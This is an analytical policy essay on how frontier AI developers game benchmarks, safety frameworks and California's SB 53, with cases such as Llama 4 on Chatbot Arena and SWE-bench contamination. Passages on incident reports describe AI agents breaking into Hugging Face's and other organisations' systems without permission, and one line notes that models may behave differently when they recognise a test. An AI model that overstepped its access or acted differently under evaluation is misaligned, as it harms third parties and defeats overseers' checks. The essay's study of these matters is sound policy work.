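Frontier developers already compete on reported measures, though governments set few of them. A high rank on a public leaderboard helps a company sell its model, attract investors and recruit researchers. Most known cases of gaming come from this competition, so they show that developers can game a measure, but not how they respond to regulation. The incentives can also differ, because a developer wants a high score on a leaderboard but benefits from a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, which lets it release the model with fewer safeguards.

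### Testing many versions and publishing one

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under aliases and published only the best result. In early 2025 Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. The study found no academic laboratory doing the same.

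Publishing the best of several scores helps the developer even if every version is equally good. Each score is partly luck because it depends on a limited number of votes, and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. If luck typically shifts a score by 10 points, as the published error margins of about 20 points roughly imply, the best of 10 identical versions would score about 15 points above their true strength on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above.

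Singh and colleagues tried this by entering the same small model twice without telling the organisers. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the advantage is much smaller than the researchers claim. By LMArena's calculation, a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as visitors vote on the published model. LMArena also argues that the gap between the identical entries is ordinary noise, because their error margins overlap. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. LMArena's criticism of the simulations is stronger. The simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed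 the versions would vary, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent, putting the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests. LMArena replies that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Both sides agree that developers could test several versions and publish one. LMArena says this helps developers find their best model. That defense is reasonable if customers get the same version.

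Developers also collect visitors' questions from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a small model on a mixture containing 70 per cent leaderboard data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that this test uses an AI judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the leaderboard. It does show how a developer can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, as in the invented example used to explain Baker's model.

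### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, and Meta promoted the result heavily. Testers soon reported that the model performed differently elsewhere, and Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version". LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, which showed that this version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the publicly downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

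LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the entry's name. Meta had not explained that the freely available model was a different one. LMArena promised to change its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and by September 2025 it listed only generally available models.

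Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained the models on test questions. He blamed their uneven quality on early problems with how other services ran them. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun's account warrants some caution because he was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI operation, but it fits what Meta had already admitted about the leaderboard.

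Maverick's rank of 32nd may also be misleading, because many models on the list had very close scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release, on an index that combines several tests. Outside evaluators also made mistakes that hurt Meta. Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, at first rejected answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, its score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43.

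### Leaked questions and broken tests

Developers can also get misleading scores by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a repair, which must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the set, which it had created from an earlier version in 2024.

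OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original repairs, so this material had been in their training data. In another case, an OpenAI model had information about a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem never mentioned.

This doesn't show that anyone cheated, because the test problems came from public code and developers train models on large amounts of it. But a developer that benefits from a high score has little reason to search its training data for test problems, and the finished model would look much the same whether the developer was careless or included them on purpose. Evidence of intent would have to come from the developer's records or staff.

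OpenAI also examined 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected correct repairs for not using a function name that the instructions never gave. The faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

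OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Although the best models' score on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 per cent of the set. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial repair passes. Others test for details missing from the instructions, which a model can supply only by guessing or by having seen the answer.

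These errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding tests to help judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability under its safety framework. A test that rejects correct answers makes the model look less capable. The developer has good reason to find this fault when it lowers a leaderboard score, but less reason when it could let the developer avoid extra safeguards. Errors that favour the developer may therefore last longer, even without cheating.

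### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Some tests that developers present as measures of safety mainly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one ability score. This score accounted for about 70 per cent of the differences between the models' results on those tests. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

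| Test of how well a model satisfies people's preferences | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

MT-Bench correlated more closely with general ability than the ability tests did with one another (0.68 on average). Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They don't show that developers do this deliberately. A more capable model may be safer in some respects because it makes fewer accidental mistakes. But it could also do more harm if someone misused it, and a test of whether people like its answers wouldn't measure that risk.

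The result is evidence of the difficulty that Arbel acknowledged with his tax credit. If a government paid developers for higher scores on such tests, a company could collect the money for a larger model it was going to train anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with general ability. A regulator could also pay only for the part of a safety score above what is normal for models of the same ability. That would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable on the ability tests, so the regulator would need to run those tests itself.

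The models measured date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones. Ren and colleagues found it hard to tell in advance which safety tests would correlate with ability, so a regulator would have to repeat the calculation with recent models.

### Safety frameworks that change without notice

Safety frameworks began mostly as voluntary documents, but California and the EU now use them to judge compliance. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the published versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of successive versions. It traced 710 commitments and checked whether a developer's own account of a revision would tell a reader what had changed.

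In 64 per cent of the significant changes, the account left out which commitment or type of commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. In 30 per cent of them, it omitted even the type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the first, stricter standard, developers left 70 per cent of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

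Zhu considers two explanations. Staff who write a list of changes may record only the ones they had in mind, which would hide weakenings and strengthenings about equally often. Organisations may also present an image that differs from what they do, which would hide unfavourable changes more often. The figures fit the second explanation better, but they don't prove that anyone meant to hide a particular change.

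The estimate has weaknesses. A Claude model made the first classification, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the 12 developers. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, and no second person coded them. He also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, which raises the share of weakenings. Not every weakening is gaming, since a developer may drop a test that has turned out to be useless.

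California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why the framework changed but needn't list what changed, and he proposes requiring a full list. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each recent revision of its main safety policy. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five significant changes. For a separate compliance document, Anthropic lists what changed across four versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the document, so readers can't check the list.

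### An early dispute under California's law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

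OpenAI replied that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and had included a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for high-risk models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for independent work, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

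OpenAI thus wrote the rule, chose the tests and interpreted the rule when a product was ready for sale. This would let a developer avoid a burdensome safeguard without making a false statement. However, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as high risk without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. A company seeking only the least demanding reading of its rule could have waited for proof.

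An early release brought a commercial reward from the market and a possible legal penalty. In February, California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the claim that OpenAI broke the law is an allegation, not a finding. A similar dispute followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project and Encode, an advocacy group, thought an internal OpenAI model had reached "critical", the framework's highest level of cyber risk. The framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue.

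### Thin filings about training data

Another Californian law, AB 2013, itself created the measure by requiring developers to publish information about the data they use for training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a January 2026 paper on the first filings, describes OpenAI's as a short document with general statements, such as that the company also uses synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to phones, though it admitted that it might train on copyrighted material and consumer information.

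Both companies gained by keeping details of their data from rivals and possible plaintiffs. They may have had good reasons, since training data is commercially valuable. The paper also describes a legal challenge over what disclosure would reveal about how companies such as xAI train their models. The filings are still evidence that developers may respond to a vague duty with a vague document. Staff at the EU's AI Office can ask signatories of the Code for more detail, but this protects the public only if staff use that power.

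### Staying below a compute threshold

Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute may give developers a reason to train smaller models. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5. This would be an example of that incentive at work only if OpenAI did it to avoid regulation.

The timing gives little support to that explanation. Newsom signed SB 53 about seven weeks after the release, although OpenAI could have anticipated the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which legislators had discussed since at least 2024. According to Epoch, new methods for improving a model after its initial training offered larger gains for the same compute, so OpenAI could get a better product from a smaller model. SB 53 also counts the compute used in this later training. OpenAI has since applied its safety framework to new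 models and declared that it complies with SB 53, which would be odd for a company trying to avoid being covered by the law.

Stronger evidence would be an internal document that mentioned the threshold, or a cluster of models just below it. Economists could detect a similar cluster in Chinese companies' research spending because thousands of companies reported figures. Few AI models come close to the compute threshold, and outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a model used. Their errors may be larger than the distance between the model and the threshold. No known evidence ties a developer's choice of model size to a compute threshold.

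Models can also fall below a threshold for reasons other than avoidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that California's threshold would not have covered the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American ones. From 2027, a state department must report every year on whether the thresholds need updating. Developers could have more reason to avoid the thresholds if the duties above them become expensive.

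### Matching the cases to the types of gaming

The table uses the types identified among public bodies and contractors. It separates what developers did from what anyone has shown about their intentions.

| Case | Who gained | How it was found | Incentive | Type | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many versions on Chatbot Arena | Developers that tested many versions | Researchers analysed contests | Market | Choosing the cases | Deliberate testing, which LMArena allowed |
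| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Testers compared versions; LMArena released the votes | Market | Choosing the cases | Deliberate use of a special version; rule unclear |
| SWE-bench problems in training data | Developers whose models had seen the problems | OpenAI questioned the models | Market | Improving only the measured spot | None shown |
| Faulty SWE-bench tests | No developer consistently | Engineers reviewed the problems | None needed | Error | None |
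| Safety scores that follow ability | Any developer that presents ability as safety | Researchers compared scores | Market and reputation | Relabelling | None shown |
| Unannounced weakening of frameworks | Developers with fewer commitments to keep | Zhu compared versions | Reputation; now also law | Lowering the standard | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, if the allegation is right | Midas Project compared the framework with the release | Market; the law added a penalty | Lowering the standard | Disputed |
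| AB 2013 filings | OpenAI and Google | Researchers read the filings | Law | Not in the earlier typology | Probably deliberate, but not shown to be illegal |

The last case doesn't fit the earlier types because American states had to report numbers under their welfare targets, whereas a developer can meet a duty to publish with an uninformative document. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking questions that need a definite answer, such as which model version a developer tested and who ran the test. None of the cases in the table is a proven falsification, so the audit threshold for false reports in the earlier worked example is little help here.

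### Outside evaluators

Outsiders found most of these problems by comparing public material, such as two versions of a model or a framework with a later release. Publicity then produced quick results in the Llama 4 case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) argues that public assessment can push developers to improve, particularly if their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. It also predicts that such assessments will help regulators identify gaps in the law. But outsiders can't make the same comparisons for unreleased models or confidential filings.

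An outside evaluator may also depend on the companies it evaluates. LMArena needs developers to supply models, and it shows visitors the strongest ones more often. OpenAI's audits of the programming tests were careful and covered rivals' models, but OpenAI competes with those rivals and chose which tests to examine. Government evaluators would have less commercial interest in the result, but they would still need access to the models and staff who can spot a faulty test.

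*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about self-reporting. It says a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only internally, but predicts that the incentive to do so will be weak. Its proposed reports would leave a written record that regulators could use if a claim later turned out to be misleading. That record deters a developer only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and SB 53 doesn't require outside auditors.

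### Unannounced tests

A regulator could prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode by testing the released model through an ordinary customer account. The developer would not know which customer was the regulator, so it couldn't easily supply a special version. Using new questions would also make it harder for developers to benefit from leaked ones. For this reason OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately.

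Outsiders can't check secret test questions for mistakes. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench because they could read its problems and tests. A regulator could let independent reviewers examine secret questions, then publish each set after use and replace it. The regulator would also need the developer's cooperation to test internal models, which customers can't use. Models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a test that surprises the developer may not show how the model normally behaves.

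### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal dangers that no test covered. They are harder than tests to game through preparation, but a developer can still decide that an event doesn't qualify. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves a large gap. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that developers must notify the state only of critical incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

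Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 also didn't cover incidents disclosed later, in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems without permission. Nor did it cover a previously undisclosed case in May in which, according to Reuters, agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The developers didn't have to game the law to avoid reporting these events to California. But if legislators required more reports and kept the exclusion, a developer could label more of its internal work as evaluation.

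Newsom's office responded that legislators had designed the law so that they could update it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the proposal might help prevent a disaster but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's guide *Trust but Verify*, likewise want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report close calls during testing would help, provided that developers were not fined for those they reported promptly, since often only the developer knows that one happened.

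## Whether outside incentives weaken AI developers' commitment to safety

Incentives weaken AI developers' commitment to safety if a government's rewards for some safety work, or fines for skipping it, make the people involved less willing to do other safety work, so that developers do less of it than they would have without the incentive. The record of gaming provides little evidence about whether this happens.

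To show that outside incentives weaken commitment to safety, researchers would need to find that safety work beyond what a law requires had fallen at the developers it covers, compared with developers outside it. They would then have to rule out other causes, such as a rival's faster releases or cautious legal advice. They would also need evidence that developers had become less willing to do the work, because a company that has only moved staff to the required tests can move them back. Such evidence could include a fall that continued after the incentive ended.

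So far, the record covers only penalties, and the main ones date only from 2026.

### Promises without penalties

The promises companies made to governments before these laws give a rough idea of how committed the companies were to safety at the start. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple added its name in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024.

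The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection met the test for empowering their trust and safety teams. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

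A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information for just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The researchers were also generous, giving companies without audio or image models full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Two scorers initially agreed on about three quarters of the answers. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had measured the companies before they signed.

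The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The forum's members include the leading American frontier developers, so the new laws cover the companies with the most voluntary effort to cut. Under India's spending rule, the companies that cut back were large ones already spending more than the legal minimum.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By November 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

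A published safety framework is weak evidence of commitment unless the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By then, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

### Precautions that no law required

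A costly precaution is better evidence of a developer's commitment to safety than a promise. In May 2025, before California's law existed, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says it was unsure whether its models had become capable enough for its own policy to require these safeguards. It also supported a laboratory trial to learn how much its models could help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so they show that it was willing to act on uncertain evidence when the cost was moderate.

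OpenAI took a similar precaution after the law took effect, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk without definitive evidence. It also promised stronger controls, more isolated testing environments and more spending on safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By then it had strong reasons to reassure the public and regulators, so these promises are weaker evidence of its motives.

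California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and blamed the break-in on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI can contest this allegation in court. Even if the allegation is correct, it would be evidence of crowding out only if an incentive made that culture worse.

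### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

The event that looks most like a loss of commitment is a change to Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after California's law did.

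In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare Anthropic's old and new safety policies. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. The old policy would have required it to protect sufficiently capable models from theft by foreign governments, while the new policy only recommends that the industry do so. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

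The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. The reports also cover models used only inside the company that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. Another new document lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not guarantee to meet. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way, though California already requires some of the same information in confidential reports.

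The table compares four explanations for the change.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out by California's law | Anthropic cuts safety work that the law doesn't require | It weakened promises about the future but kept existing safeguards and added public reports |
| Competition | It drops costly promises that rivals don't share | It made the costliest safeguards depend on what rivals do |
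| Legal exposure | It keeps ambitious promises out of documents the state can enforce | It had created a separate compliance document two months earlier |
| A badly designed pledge | It replaces the pledge with more workable goals | It published goals that it can miss without having to stop |

Competition fits best as the reason Anthropic did not keep its pledge. The company argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead. A SAFE developer in the race model is in the same position. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If that is right, more regulation of its rivals would have made the pledge easier to keep.

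The pledge had also begun to weaken almost a year before California's governor signed SB 53. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic loosen them if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

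Anthropic's own reasons include problems with the pledge itself. It found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Some of the strictest safeguards might have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

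Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. The pledge worked like a self-imposed penalty and created the same temptation as New York's original release ban. Removing the pledge may make the company more candid in its risk assessments, but it also removes a reason to finish the safeguards on time.

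Legal exposure probably played a smaller part. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The pledge was therefore already outside the compliance framework, although a court might not treat the two as separate.

Anthropic's announcement gives the crowding-out explanation some support, because it lists the new state and European laws among the successes of the company's old policy. Anthropic may have felt freer to relax its own promises because regulators had taken over part of the policy's role. But it also complained that governments had done too little, so this is at most a minor factor.

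All these explanations rely partly on what Anthropic chose to say, and the company benefits commercially from being free to continue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund are more favourable because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. But they also say Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If other developers did so, commitment to safety would fall across the industry without any government incentive.

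### Safety frameworks before and after California's law

If the law had weakened commitment, safety frameworks might have become narrower after January 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides a baseline from the month before, scoring 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores were low overall, partly because many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check whether it had done it. A proper comparison would require scoring the later versions on the same criteria.

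Zhu found that three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. This is consistent with crowding out, but it does not show that the law was responsible, because developers were already revising their frameworks for commercial and technical reasons before the law existed. Comparing the revisions made before and after January 2026 would help show whether the law played a part.

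Anthropic's policy also shows how hard such comparisons can be. Its list of policy versions includes marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0, which dropped the pledge. The company may have rewritten too much of the text for a marked-up copy to be readable, and its announcement did explain the main changes.

The clearest change since the law is that two leading developers now each have two frameworks. Anthropic's compliance framework covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Its voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear threats or mentions cyberattacks. The document written for regulators therefore covers more kinds of risk than the company's own statement of good practice.

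OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of Fortune's reporting. It requires OpenAI to rate each new model's risk from one to three in every category, and these ratings determine the safeguards.

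The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has not published these levels for any major model since then, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the missing assessments include the one for loss of control. OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the basis of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

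If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did the opposite of what the crowding-out claim predicts. It kept doing its voluntary assessments and neglected the ones it had promised in its compliance document. By this account, the law produced a fuller document, but the company treated it as a formality. However, the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so the voluntary assessments may not make up for the neglected ones.

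Even a good comparison might show little effect, because lawmakers based the duties on what careful developers already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that follow industry practice became law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. Requirements this modest force few improvements, though they may still suggest that meeting the minimum is enough.

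Bonta's lawsuit could have a larger effect on what developers promise. According to the Los Angeles Times, the case relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, which applies to more than safety frameworks. If it succeeds, a developer that falls short of an ambitious public promise may risk a similar claim, wherever it made the promise. Its lawyers may advise it to promise less. Public commitments would then shrink even if nobody in the company cared less about safety.

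### When safety work becomes paperwork

Staff can describe changes that don't appear in published frameworks. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches. Managers set goals using metrics, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. People who raised concerns also took personal risks. Most of this pressure came from commercial goals, so removing legal incentives would not have restored attention to ethics.

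Legal pressure sometimes helps employees who are already committed to safety. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed industry practitioners and found that companies commonly acted on responsible AI issues only under outside pressure, such as regulation or media attention. Where that is true, a company has little commitment of its own for a law to weaken, though individual employees may have plenty. Madaio and colleagues (2020) developed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, who saw a risk that colleagues would use it to tick boxes but also thought that a formal process could support employees who had been raising problems on their own initiative.

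Privacy law has a longer record. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) is based on interviews with corporate privacy officers in five countries. Officers in the United States and Germany tended to have more influence over company strategy and product design, while those in France and Spain focused more on meeting formal requirements. The American officers said that broad legal standards, uncertain enforcement and the embarrassment of disclosing data breaches had strengthened their position. This suggests that a legal duty can strengthen a specialist team, particularly if managers can't meet it just by completing paperwork.

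Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews and observation in the technology industry, was gloomier. He found that companies had turned privacy duties into assessments, training records and other paperwork, while engineers kept designing products that collected as much data as before. Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview officers whom others regarded as leaders in the field, so their sample probably favours companies where the law had worked well.

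These interviews took place before California's law, and most concern fairness or privacy. A safety researcher at a frontier developer, by contrast, may believe that a mistake could kill many people. Filling in forms may be less likely to weaken that belief, but the researcher could also become frustrated more quickly if forms replaced real work. The Los Angeles Times reports that industry insiders have warned in recent months that AI is developing too fast, so concern about the risks has not disappeared since the law took effect.

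### A study that could settle it

No available evidence shows that a reward or penalty has made a frontier developer less willing to work on safety. That evidence is too thin to rule this out, because developers publish little about safety work that no rule requires. The effect of competition on developers' safety promises is better documented, mainly because Anthropic has described it openly.

A regulator or independent institute could test whether outside incentives weaken commitment to safety, with the developers' cooperation. It might list 40 safety activities at each developer, including required tests and open-ended investigations. Each year, it would choose ten by lottery for a detailed audit, with fines for poor work, and tell the developer which ones. Researchers would then compare the effort spent on each activity before, during and after its audit. They should use existing project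 and computing records, because engineers could find it controlling to have to log every hour.

The table shows three results the study might find, using invented figures for weekly hours of work. The audited activity is under audit only in the middle period.

| Result | Audited activity (before, during, after) | Activity never audited (before, during, after) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff move to audited work and then return | 10, 14, 10 | 10, 8, 10 |
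| Staff lose willingness | 10, 14, 6 | 10, 8, 8 |
| Staff form a lasting habit | 10, 14, 12 | 10, 10, 10 |

In the first case, the audit has only shifted effort, as the multitask model predicts. The second looks like crowding out, because both activities stay below their starting level after the audit ends. A rival's sudden release could also reduce both, but the lottery made the two groups alike, so the release would be unlikely to reduce the previously audited activity more.

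The lottery would miss a loss of commitment that affected all 40 activities equally. To detect that, researchers would have to compare developers, and there are very few of them. If a government applied a rule to three of six developers at random, it could choose the three in 20 ways. Even if the rule had no effect, the three regulated developers would have the three largest falls in unregulated safety work one time in 20.

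An outside body could therefore also survey staff anonymously every six months, asking how often they investigate problems that no rule covers, whether managers support them, and what happens to those who try to delay a release. The answers would need protection from employers and regulators, since staff who feared either might describe the company as they wanted it to appear. Illinois's requirement for outside audits begins in 2028, so researchers could collect a year of answers first, in 2027.

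The effect of rewards would be easier to test if a government introduced a tax credit or grant for safety research. It could choose eligible projects by lottery and fund them for two years. After the funding ended, researchers could compare how many of the funded teams continued the work with how many of the unfunded applicants did.
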